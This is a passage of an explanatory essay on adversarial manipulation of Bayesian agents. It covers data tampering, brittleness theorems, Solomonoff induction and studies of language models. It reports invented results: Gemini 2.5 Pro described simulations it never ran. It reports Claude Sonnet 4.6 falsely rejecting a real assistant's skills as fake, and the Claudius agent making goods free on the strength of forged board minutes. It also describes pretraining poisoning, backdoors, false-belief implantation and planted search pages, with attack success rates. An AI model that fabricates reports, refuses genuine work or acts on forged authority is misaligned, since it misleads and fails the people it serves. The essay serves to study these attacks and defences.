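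An attacker who alters values also has to avoid suspicion. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) considers a supermarket that forecasts weekend demand for a product from its daily sales. An attacker can falsify the last three weeks of sales figures and wants the supermarket to order too little. Each day, the supermarket checks its model by calculating the ratio of how well it predicted that day's sales to how well an alternative model did. It multiplies these ratios over recent days, and a very low result sets off an alarm.

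Naveiro tried two attacks, and both reduced the order from 136 units to 116. The first made the smallest changes that would achieve the goal, but it would probably have set off the alarm. The second chose the changes that kept the ratios as high as possible. It lowered the sales figures gradually over three weekends, so the model adapted to what looked like falling demand, and the ratios stayed close to those for the real data. Checking whether data fit the agent's model gives little protection against an attacker who knows the model and can fit the false data to it.

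### Counting the records a conclusion depends on

The same mathematics is useful to an analyst who doesn't suspect tampering. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An automatic finite-sample robustness metric*, look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Their method calculates each record's influence once, using all the data, and ranks the records by it. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to posteriors estimated by random sampling, and Carreau and colleagues took their microcredit model from that work.

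Naveiro and colleagues point out that the simplest version of their attack is essentially the same calculation. The attacker ranks the records once and deletes those at the top. This is fast, but the ranking becomes outdated as the posterior changes. On the soil samples, the simple attack failed to remove the flooding effect even after 40 deletions. Of the three attacks that kept recalculating the influences, two came close with 20 deletions and the third needed 30.

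An audit that ranks records only once can make a conclusion look safer than it is, because it may miss a small set of records whose removal would reverse the conclusion. If the audit finds a candidate set and the conclusion reverses when the analyst refits the model without it, the conclusion is fragile. It may still be correct, since the influential records can be genuine.

Each of these audits tests one conclusion and ignores the effect on everything else, while Carreau and colleagues try to preserve the agent's other beliefs in their attacks. When they allowed a single deletion in the microcredit trial and set a modest target, their method did not delete the extreme record that would have moved the effect most, because doing so would have changed the model's estimate of the noise too much. It deleted a different record, and the estimated effect rose only from −4.71 to −3.67.

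### Small errors in the model

A small error in the agent's model can also change its posterior, even when the data are unaltered. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) uses the term "brittleness" for this and proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the agent's conclusion if its observations are sufficiently fine-grained.

Suppose a sensor has 1,000 possible readings, and two hypotheses each give every reading a probability of 0.001. The agent sees reading 417 and keeps its prior of 0.3 in the first hypothesis. Now suppose an adversary alters the second hypothesis so that it gives reading 417 a probability of zero and spreads the 0.001 over the other readings. This changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001, but the same reading now makes the agent certain of the first hypothesis. Altering the first hypothesis instead would make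 it certain of the second. This couldn't happen with a fair coin flip, because an error of 0.001 changes the probability of heads by only 0.2% of its value.

The first theorem of Owhadi and colleagues applies this idea to most standard statistical models. If the readings are fine enough, then for any size of error, however small, there are models within that error of the original that give the agent almost any estimate it previously considered possible. More observations don't prevent this, because the altered model only has to make one of them nearly impossible under the hypotheses the attacker wants to eliminate.

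The second theorem covers an agent that has settled only some features of its prior. Suppose it wants to know the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. It has decided how probable different values of the first $k$ moments are (the average, the average square and so on), but nothing more. Its prior estimate of the average is 1/2. After one observation with precision $\delta$, the highest estimate compatible with what it has decided is at least

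$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}$$

For $k=1$, this exceeds 0.9 once the precision is about one part in a million. For $k=2$, the formula requires a precision of about five parts in $10^{11}$, but brittleness may set in at a coarser precision because the formula is only a lower bound. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the problem does not seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method, so it may be unfair to criticize Bayesians in particular for it.

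One objection is that the worst models depend on the data. The altered hypothesis has a gap where the observation fell, and an honest observation would rarely fall into a narrow gap chosen beforehand. Owhadi and colleagues answer that every worst-case analysis of this kind chooses the model after seeing the data. The objection is also weaker when there is an adversary. An adversary that supplies the model after seeing the data can put the gap where the observation fell, and one that knows of a gap in the agent's model can falsify an observation so that it falls into the gap.

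It might seem enough to exclude models that make the observed data very improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this by requiring every model to give each observation a probability within a factor $\gamma$ of some reference value. In their example, the agent's prior probability for an event can be at most 0.5. After $n$ very precise observations, the highest possible posterior is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}}$$

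If $\gamma$ is 1.1, an observation can be 1.1 times as probable as the reference under one model and 1/1.1 times as probable under another, a likelihood ratio of 1.21. Over 25 observations, these ratios multiply to about 117, and the highest possible posterior is 0.99. Only $\gamma=1$ removes the problem entirely, but then the data are equally probable under every model and the agent cannot learn anything from them.

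The main reply is that a small error does lead to a small change in the posterior if the error is measured by the change in the log-likelihood of the observed data, averaged over the prior, as in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019). The probability of any event then changes by at most the error divided by $Z$, the average likelihood of the data under the prior, with likelihoods scaled so that none exceeds 1. If the error is 0.01 and $Z$ is 0.1, no probability changes by more than 0.1.

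In the sensor example, the altered hypothesis lowers the likelihood of reading 417 from 0.001 to zero. The log-likelihood falls to minus infinity, so Sprungk would not count this as a small error. But the guarantee weakens as the agent learns more, because $Z$ shrinks as the data narrow the range of hypotheses. If $Z$ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 could change a probability by any amount. Sprungk concludes that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive as the posterior concentrates.

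Both results are correct, and which matters more depends on the errors the agent can rule out. It can find errors in the probabilities of common events by comparing its predictions with past frequencies. It cannot use this method to check the probability of a reading it has hardly ever seen, but Bayes' rule uses that probability when the reading occurs. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) notes that brittleness appears as the resolution of the data becomes infinitely fine, so the agent can reduce the danger by recording less detail. If the sensor rounds its 1,000 readings to ten equally probable values, an error of 0.001 changes a likelihood by at most 1%, although such errors can still add up over many observations.

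## Planted evidence and today's AI systems

Developers train language models to predict text, and this training does not guarantee that the models will update by Bayes' rule. How much of the theory applies to them therefore depends on how they respond to evidence in practice, and on whether they account for the chance that someone planted it.

### How far language models update by Bayes' rule

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to. Each model received a prior, the distribution of the proteins' hidden attributes in each class, and the probability of each experimental result given those attributes. From these it had to calculate how probable each result was for each class. It chose and ran up to six experiments, and the researchers compared its stated beliefs with the exact posterior.

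Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. But when newer models could reason before answering, their posteriors were almost exact. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, performed as well as the ideal Bayesian, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, the probabilities of the results for each class had no exact formula, so the model had to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro realized without help that it needed to simulate, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to code, it matched the ideal Bayesian again.

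A model's beliefs are less consistent across separate conversations than within one. Suppose it gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if the first happens, and 0.50 for the same bet on the second. If it buys both, it spends 1.10 and gets back at most 1. When Filbry and Melo's team asked related questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers allowed a sure loss of this kind for almost every model and rule of probability they tested. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

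*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models update more consistently, based on tests of five model families that had not been trained as assistants. *BayesBench* (2026) compared seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updates that were roughly Bayesian at first became less so as play went on.

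A model can also neglect its prior. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model had a strong prior belief and then saw experimental evidence. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.74, but the model answered 0.51, no better than a guess. Such neglect lets an adversary succeed with much weaker evidence. Raising a belief from 0.01 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of 1,881, but if an agent starts every claim at 0.5, a ratio of 19 is enough.

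So the arithmetic of updating is no longer the main obstacle, at least for models that can reason and run code on a well-defined problem. But Filbry and colleagues told the models exactly how the test results were produced. A model that reads a web page has to judge how the page came about, and its likelihoods should include the chance that somebody wrote the page to influence it. If it ignores that chance, it is a naive agent even if it multiplies the likelihood ratios correctly.

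### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish.

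Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, but the number of planted documents was always 100, 250 or 500. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but it worked on models of every size with 250, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This differs from the attacks on averages and regressions, where an adversary has to control a roughly constant share of the data. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. It therefore provides no evidence about what the model should do after the trigger (its likelihood ratio is 1) and doesn't counteract the planted documents. This explanation is incomplete, because when Souly and colleagues continued to train some models on clean text alone, a backdoor that made them switch from English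 to German slowly faded. An ideal Bayesian would not have forgotten what it had learned about the trigger.

The result has other limits. The behaviours were simple, and the largest model was far smaller than the trillion-parameter systems some companies now offer. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found that planted behaviour can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and does so more often in larger ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to planted text changes during training.

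A backdoor is closer to a hidden instruction than to false evidence, since it ties an action to a trigger and need not change what the model predicts about the world. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied planted claims instead in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They first estimated how much text from public comment sections ends up in training data. About 3.4% of the web pages in their sample had comments. A simulated comment survived text extraction on 72% of those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Together, these figures imply that comments from about 0.13% of all pages would reach the training data. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one widely used collection.

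They then trained models on text that included a small amount of praise for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company on new questions.

| Share of planted text | Before training as an assistant | After training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
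| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The planted claims clearly biased the original model, but most of the effect disappeared after Graf and colleagues trained it to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one difference is that ordinary text often discusses Boeing and Airbus and never mentions an obscure trigger. The 250-document result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model believes about a widely discussed subject.

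### How deep an implanted belief goes

Researchers sometimes implant false beliefs, for example to make a model believe it is in a situation they cannot stage. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted, then train the target model on them. When they say a model believes a fact, they mean it behaves as if the fact were true.

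In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could not pass their tests by only repeating this claim. The tests included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

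The trained models generally used the false facts in such tasks. They also kept believing most of the facts when a second model argued against them for four turns, or when the researchers said that the training had included something false and asked the models to reason from first principles. Models also used a false fact that was only stated in the prompt, but they often gave it up when challenged.

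The model's earlier knowledge still mattered, and beliefs in blatant falsehoods remained fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could pick it out as an error when asked to criticise a text. No single probability describes such a belief, because the model acts on it or rejects it depending on how it is asked.

Thinking for longer did not help much. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) to examine its beliefs, and it hardly ever revised them. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this, because further thought adds no new evidence. A model that treated the planted documents as an honest sample of the world's writing will reach the same answer again.

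The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then searched its internal activity for any simple pattern that separated the two. They found one that exposed most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ended. This kind of inspection is therefore least likely to catch the lies that an adversary could most easily get a model to accept.

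Slocum and colleagues controlled the last stage of training and half of its text, which few outside adversaries could do. Their experiment shows how a model behaves once it has acquired a false belief, but it provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could give it one.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing before each document the fact it assumed, and tested the model on facts that were not in its training data. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.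 However, these beliefs were weaker under challenge than those a model acquires by training on a single fact.

The original model scored so low partly because, when it went along with a supplied fact, it almost always named the source. This habit helps an agent resist manipulation, because an agent that remembers where a claim came from can discount it later if the source turns out to be unreliable. The trained model instead presented the claim as its own knowledge and invented further support for it. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for not citing its prompt, which raised the success rate further. They caution that this makes the score harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to omit the source.

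### Planted web pages

A model that searches the web finds evidence that it could not have learned in training. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed one false but plausible article at the top of the first search results. The true articles remained available, and the model could search without limit.

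GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. The older model o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models barely searched more when the false article was present (GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page views, up from 6.5), and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from only one of the worlds.

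The true claims in these worlds appeared in several independent articles, while the false one usually had a single source. An agent that compared the articles would have had good reason to reject the false one. But the models had no strong prior to rely on, because everything in the worlds was invented. On familiar subjects, a single page may have much less influence.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released up to the spring of 2026 on more realistic questions. The models had to recommend products or services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, using real search results in which the researchers had replaced one or three entries with planted ones. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the planted brand in 0% of attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The companies have since released stronger models,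 but differences this large make it unsafe to assume that a new model is robust because another one was.

The experiment also separates false evidence from planted instructions. In one pair of tests, the researchers put text in a page where a human reader would not see it, and changed only whether the text was an order to the model or a false statement.

| What the researchers planted | Average success rate, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
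|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search summary only | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source that looked authoritative | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seemed independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

These models almost never obeyed hidden instructions, but many accepted visible false evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise suspicious instructions, while a page with false information but no instructions leaves the model to draw the conclusion itself.

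Several sources were more convincing than one, which is reasonable only if they are independent. Suppose a model gives a product a 0.1 probability of being the best choice, and a favourable page has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent pages have a combined ratio of 27 and raise the probability to 0.75. If the second and third pages copy the first, the combined ratio is 3 and the probability is 0.25. If the manufacturer wrote all three and would have written them however bad the product was, the combined ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1.

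Gemini 3 Flash behaved as if different-looking pages were independent, without allowing for a single author behind several websites. When Chen and colleagues planted distinct sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference, so the model did discount obvious copies. The result in the last row of the table is more troubling. A review there cited an official-looking page, and a forum post cited both, so the sources openly depended on each other. Many models still found them more persuasive than separate endorsements, perhaps because they included an apparent authority.

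The position of the planted pages in the search results made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Shah and Ozgur had suggested that their models trusted the false article because it came first, but they tested only the top position.

Even when the model did not recommend the brand, planted sources that cited one another moved its answer noticeably towards the attacker's goal in 15% of cases. The models also could not reliably catch the problem by reviewing their own work. On questions about consumer technology, they rated the credibility of their manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the attack rated it at 0.30.

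Warning the models helped, but not enough to stop the attack. A prompt that told them to examine sources and cross-check claims lowered the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

Planted evidence can mislead a model even when it is true. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, added true documents to the pages a model could search. Each document answered a slightly different question from the one the model had been asked. For a question about a film's leading actor, for instance, the document might be about its leading actress. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. The effect was stronger when the document looked more like an answer. The models mistakenly treated the documents as evidence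 on a question that the documents didn't address.

### Manipulated agents in trade

An agent that buys and sells has to deal with people and other agents who profit from its mistakes. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, partly to measure how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. In it, AI agents acting for customers and businesses find each other, negotiate and make payments.

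Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put an AI agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. After Claudius was upgraded, the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* tested it. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), one journalist told Claudius that it was breaking an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

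An AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, later supervised Claudius. According to the newspaper's story, republished by To Vima, another staff member showed Claudius a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour, they discussed it, and everything became free again.

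These cases combine false evidence with instructions. Claudius was told to "stop charging" and given false reasons to think that it had to obey. An agent trained to ignore orders from strangers can still be vulnerable to this attack, because a forged document changes its belief about who is a stranger.

The forged minutes were weak evidence. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a board had really abolished profits that week, that a real decision would certainly have produced minutes, and that newsroom staff hoping for free snacks would otherwise forge them one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and the minutes raise the probability of a real decision only to about 1%. Claudius acted as if only a board could produce minutes. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that it may also have erred because its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once,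 had filled up with instructions and conversations.

This was an informal test of 2025 models, with no control group. In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested more systematically whether agents act on false evidence. They asked models to recommend skills, which are add-ons that give an AI assistant new abilities, and planted three sources praising a skill they had invented. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In 18 more cases covering three families of assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

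GPT-5.4-mini had resisted almost every attack in the main experiment, where it searched very little. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on prior knowledge there. That would explain why it did so badly here, because it could have no prior knowledge of a skill that did not exist.

### Refusing to believe true evidence

Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance also had a drawback. Most of the skills in this test were for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. When Chen and colleagues removed the planted pages, leaving only genuine search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of ten cases. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe, whereas GPT-5.4-mini made no such error.

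Claude's disbelief depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the assistant only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, false rejections fell from 80% to zero, although Claude still withheld a useful answer 75% of the time. It also accepted another real assistant and eight ordinary developer tools in small tests without planted pages. The problem may therefore be narrow, but nobody could have detected it from an attack success rate of 0%.

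A model that is too suspicious gets the likelihoods wrong, just as one that is too trusting does. Suppose a surprising event has a prior probability of 0.05, and reputable sites will certainly report it if it happens. If they would falsely report it one time in 100 when it hasn't happened, a report has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability to 0.84. A model that puts the false report rate at one half gives the report a ratio of 2 and arrives at 0.10, so it will miss most real news of this kind. An adversary can exploit this excess suspicion too, because a flood of fake products can make a cautious model doubt the genuine ones.

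Real news is often surprising, which puts a model with old training data at a disadvantage. Some of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues chose denied real events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Even before any training on these denials, the model often favored them because they seemed more plausible than what had happened. It had no search results in this test, so it wasn't rejecting evidence. But a model with such a prior needs stronger evidence to accept the truth than to accept a lie that fits its outdated information.

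A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. Developers often test models with invented emergencies and crimes, and Sutradhar and Roger point out that models can notice this. Suppose that 99 of every 100 apparent frauds a model finds in company files were staged by evaluators. The model should then be 99% sure that the next one is staged. If it notices a detail that is ten times as common in real files as in staged ones, the probability that the fraud is real rises only to about 9%. A model that takes more care when it believes the stakes are real could therefore be careless with a real fraud. More realistic tests make this mistake harder to avoid, because a detail stops being evidence that a situation is real once evaluators learn to imitate it.

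## Worst-case results for universal learners

Many of the losses described so far happen because the agent's hypotheses leave out the process that produces its evidence. A universal learner avoids this omission by giving some prior weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including one that describes the adversary's behaviour if that behaviour follows some program. Such learners have strong guarantees, but an adversary can get around these guarantees by predicting the agent, choosing the agent's prior, or exploiting what the agent never tries.

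### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known universal learner in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference can be turned into one of predicting how a sequence continues, so the theory treats the agent's observations as a string of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the probability of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit. The universal prior probability of a string $x$ adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

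$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of }p\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

After seeing $x$, the agent assigns probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next bit being 1. A program that printed a wrong bit has likelihood zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates it and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten 0s. A program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so the agent expects another 0. Program length depends on the programming language, though, and in a sufficiently odd language the second program is shorter. But any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a fixed translator, so changing the language changes the limit on the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

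No algorithm can calculate $M$ exactly, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will go on printing.

### The mistake bound

Suppose that the true hypothesis is a program with a prior weight of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, explains how few mistakes an agent then makes if it always bets on the bit that has more of the remaining weight behind it. When the agent errs, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that did not print the correct bit, and these drop out. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so after $m$ errors the remaining weight $W_m$ is at most $2^{-m}$. But the true program never drops out, so

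$$2^{-30}\le W_m\le 2^{-m}$$

and the agent makes at most 30 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on. An agent that worked through a list of hypotheses one at a time, moving on only when the current one failed, could make almost a billion mistakes before it reached the billionth.

If the true hypothesis is deterministic with a prior weight of $2^{-30}$, and the agent states probabilities instead of betting on one bit, the probabilities it gives to the wrong bits add up to at most 30 × ln 2, or about 21. If the true hypothesis is probabilistic with the same prior weight, the expected sum of squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the true ones is at most 10.4, so the agent is off by more than 0.1 at most about 1,040 times on average.

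For deterministic hypotheses, these bounds are stronger in one way than Ville's inequality, because the limit of 30 mistakes always holds, while Ville's inequality shows only that an adversary is unlikely to promote a falsehood.

### Choosing when the mistakes happen

The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes will occur, and Hutter notes that in general nobody can determine this. An agent that has been right a million times in a row may still make more mistakes, and it can't know how many because it doesn't know the prior weight of the true program.

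A supplier could deliver sound goods 999 times and then send a worthless load against the largest order of the year. This counts as one mistake under the bound, the same as a wrong guess about a trivial delivery. The bound on the agent's probabilities doesn't protect it either. If nearly all the weight is on "every delivery is sound" and only $2^{-30}$ is on the truth, the agent gives the worthless load a probability of about one in a billion, and that one delivery uses up all the surprise the bound allows. The attack works slightly better if the supplier avoids round numbers, because "sound until delivery 1,000" takes fewer bits to write than "sound until delivery 1,037", so a universal learner gives it more weight.

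The bound also gets weaker as the adversary makes more choices, because the true program has to describe them all. If the adversary picks each observation by tossing a coin, the shortest description is about as long as the record of observations.

### A sequence that defeats every prediction

If a computer can calculate an agent's predictions, an adversary can run the same calculation and send the opposite bit each time, making the agent wrong every time.

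For example, suppose an agent predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 in a tie. It first predicts 0, so the adversary sends 1. It then predicts 1, so the adversary sends 0. That makes a tie, so the agent predicts 0 again and the adversary sends 1. The agent gets every bit wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 101010..., follows a simple pattern.

Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction of the argument (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026), no computable prediction method can learn every computable pattern. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid made the related point that every statistical forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequences.

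Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that the sequence that defeats an agent need not be complicated. A program can generate it by running the agent's own program and flipping each prediction, so this program is at most a constant number of bits longer than the agent. An agent that can learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore be about $n$ bits long or longer, so no short computable algorithm can learn all moderately complex patterns.

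### Why the two results do not conflict

One theorem shows that the agent makes at most 30 mistakes, while the other describes an adversary that keeps it wrong forever. The theorems don't contradict each other, because the adversary in the second is not among the agent's hypotheses.

Suppose the agent has eight programs with equal weights and bets with the majority. The adversary always sends the opposite bit. The first mistake leaves at most four programs, the second at most two, the third at most one, and the fourth none, so none of the eight describes the adversary's sequence. The agent could add the sequence as a ninth hypothesis, but that would change the agent's predictions, and the adversary would send a different sequence.

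Solomonoff induction avoids this by including every program, so its mistake bound holds against every computable adversary. However, its predictions are not computable, and neither is an adversary who can work them out. Sterkenburg shows that giving the agent a more powerful kind of computer does not help, since the same argument applies at every level of computing power.

Any agent that someone could build is computable and therefore vulnerable. Neth stresses that a computable prior always gives zero probability to some computable sequence, so a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction loses the attractive property of the original, which gives every computable sequence positive probability. The adversary needs the agent's program, about as much computing time as the agent uses, and control over the next observation. If the agent announces its prediction before the adversary has to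 act, he doesn't need the program.

### What randomised forecasts and regret bounds recover

An agent that would otherwise always be wrong can do better by randomizing its predictions, provided the adversary cannot see the random outcomes. As Legg points out, the adversary can still calculate the agent's probabilities and send the less likely bit, so the agent will be right no more than about half the time.

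Regret bounds make this more general. They compare the agent with each of its own hypotheses on the sequence that actually occurred, and do not assume that any hypothesis is true. Let the loss of a forecast be $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, so a forecast of 1/2 loses one bit. If a hypothesis $\mu$ has prior weight $w$, the agent's mixture $\xi$ gives every string at least $w$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Taking logarithms,

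$$\text{loss}_\xi(x)\le \text{loss}_\mu(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

If an agent's prior gives weight 1/32 to the hypothesis that the bits come from a fair coin, then after 1,000 bits that hypothesis has a log loss of exactly 1,000 bits, and the agent has a loss of at most 1,005. An adversary who always sends the bit the agent considers less likely makes it lose at least 1,000. The adversary can therefore make the agent do no better than someone who knows nothing, but at most five bits worse.

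Similar bounds hold for the number of mistakes. An agent that chooses at random among $N$ hypotheses, with suitable weights, makes on average at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ more mistakes in $T$ rounds than the best hypothesis. This is a standard result in prediction with expert advice, the field from which Sterkenburg takes this approach. With a billion hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 320 extra mistakes. It holds even if the adversary reacts to everything except the agent's random choice in the current round.

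These comparisons hold the sequence fixed. On the sequence 101010, "always predict 1" would have been right half the time. But if the agent had always predicted 1, the adversary would have sent only 0s.

### A predictor that belongs to its own hypotheses

A reflective oracle can bring the adversary back inside the agent's model. It is an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It may answer at random when a definite answer would create a contradiction.

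Suppose the adversary sends 0 if the agent gives more than 1/2 to a 1, and 1 if it gives less. A forecast of 0.6 guarantees a 0 and a forecast of 0.4 guarantees a 1, so neither can be right. If the adversary asks a reflective oracle about the forecast, the oracle may randomise its answer when the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the next bit can then be random too. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a universal predictor built on this idea. The predictor's class of hypotheses includes both itself and an adversary who consults its forecasts, so the adversary can make it badly wrong only a limited number of times. Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. These results don't directly protect a physical agent. Researchers have found reflective oracles that a computer can approximate in the limit, but the computer has no way to tell when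 its current answer is final.

### When the adversary chooses only the questions

An adversary usually controls only part of what the agent sees. Someone trying to evade an image classifier chooses the images but not the correct labels. The rule for the labels may be simple even though no short program describes the images.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied the simplest case, in which every even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They proved that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so the probabilities that $M$ gives to a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 1. For some choices of the odd bits, this shortfall does not converge to 0. If the agent rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, it learns this pattern and any other deterministic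 pattern that a program can check.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, worked out how fast the rescaled version learns. One of their examples is a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic model of films would be enormously complex, so the ordinary mistake bound is useless. They found that the squared errors on the labels still have a finite total, so errors above any given size eventually stop. For rules that run within a fixed time limit, this total grows only as a power of the rule's length. Even when the correct label is always 0, however, an adversary who picks the inputs can make the total of the unsquared errors as large as he likes, although it grows very slowly.

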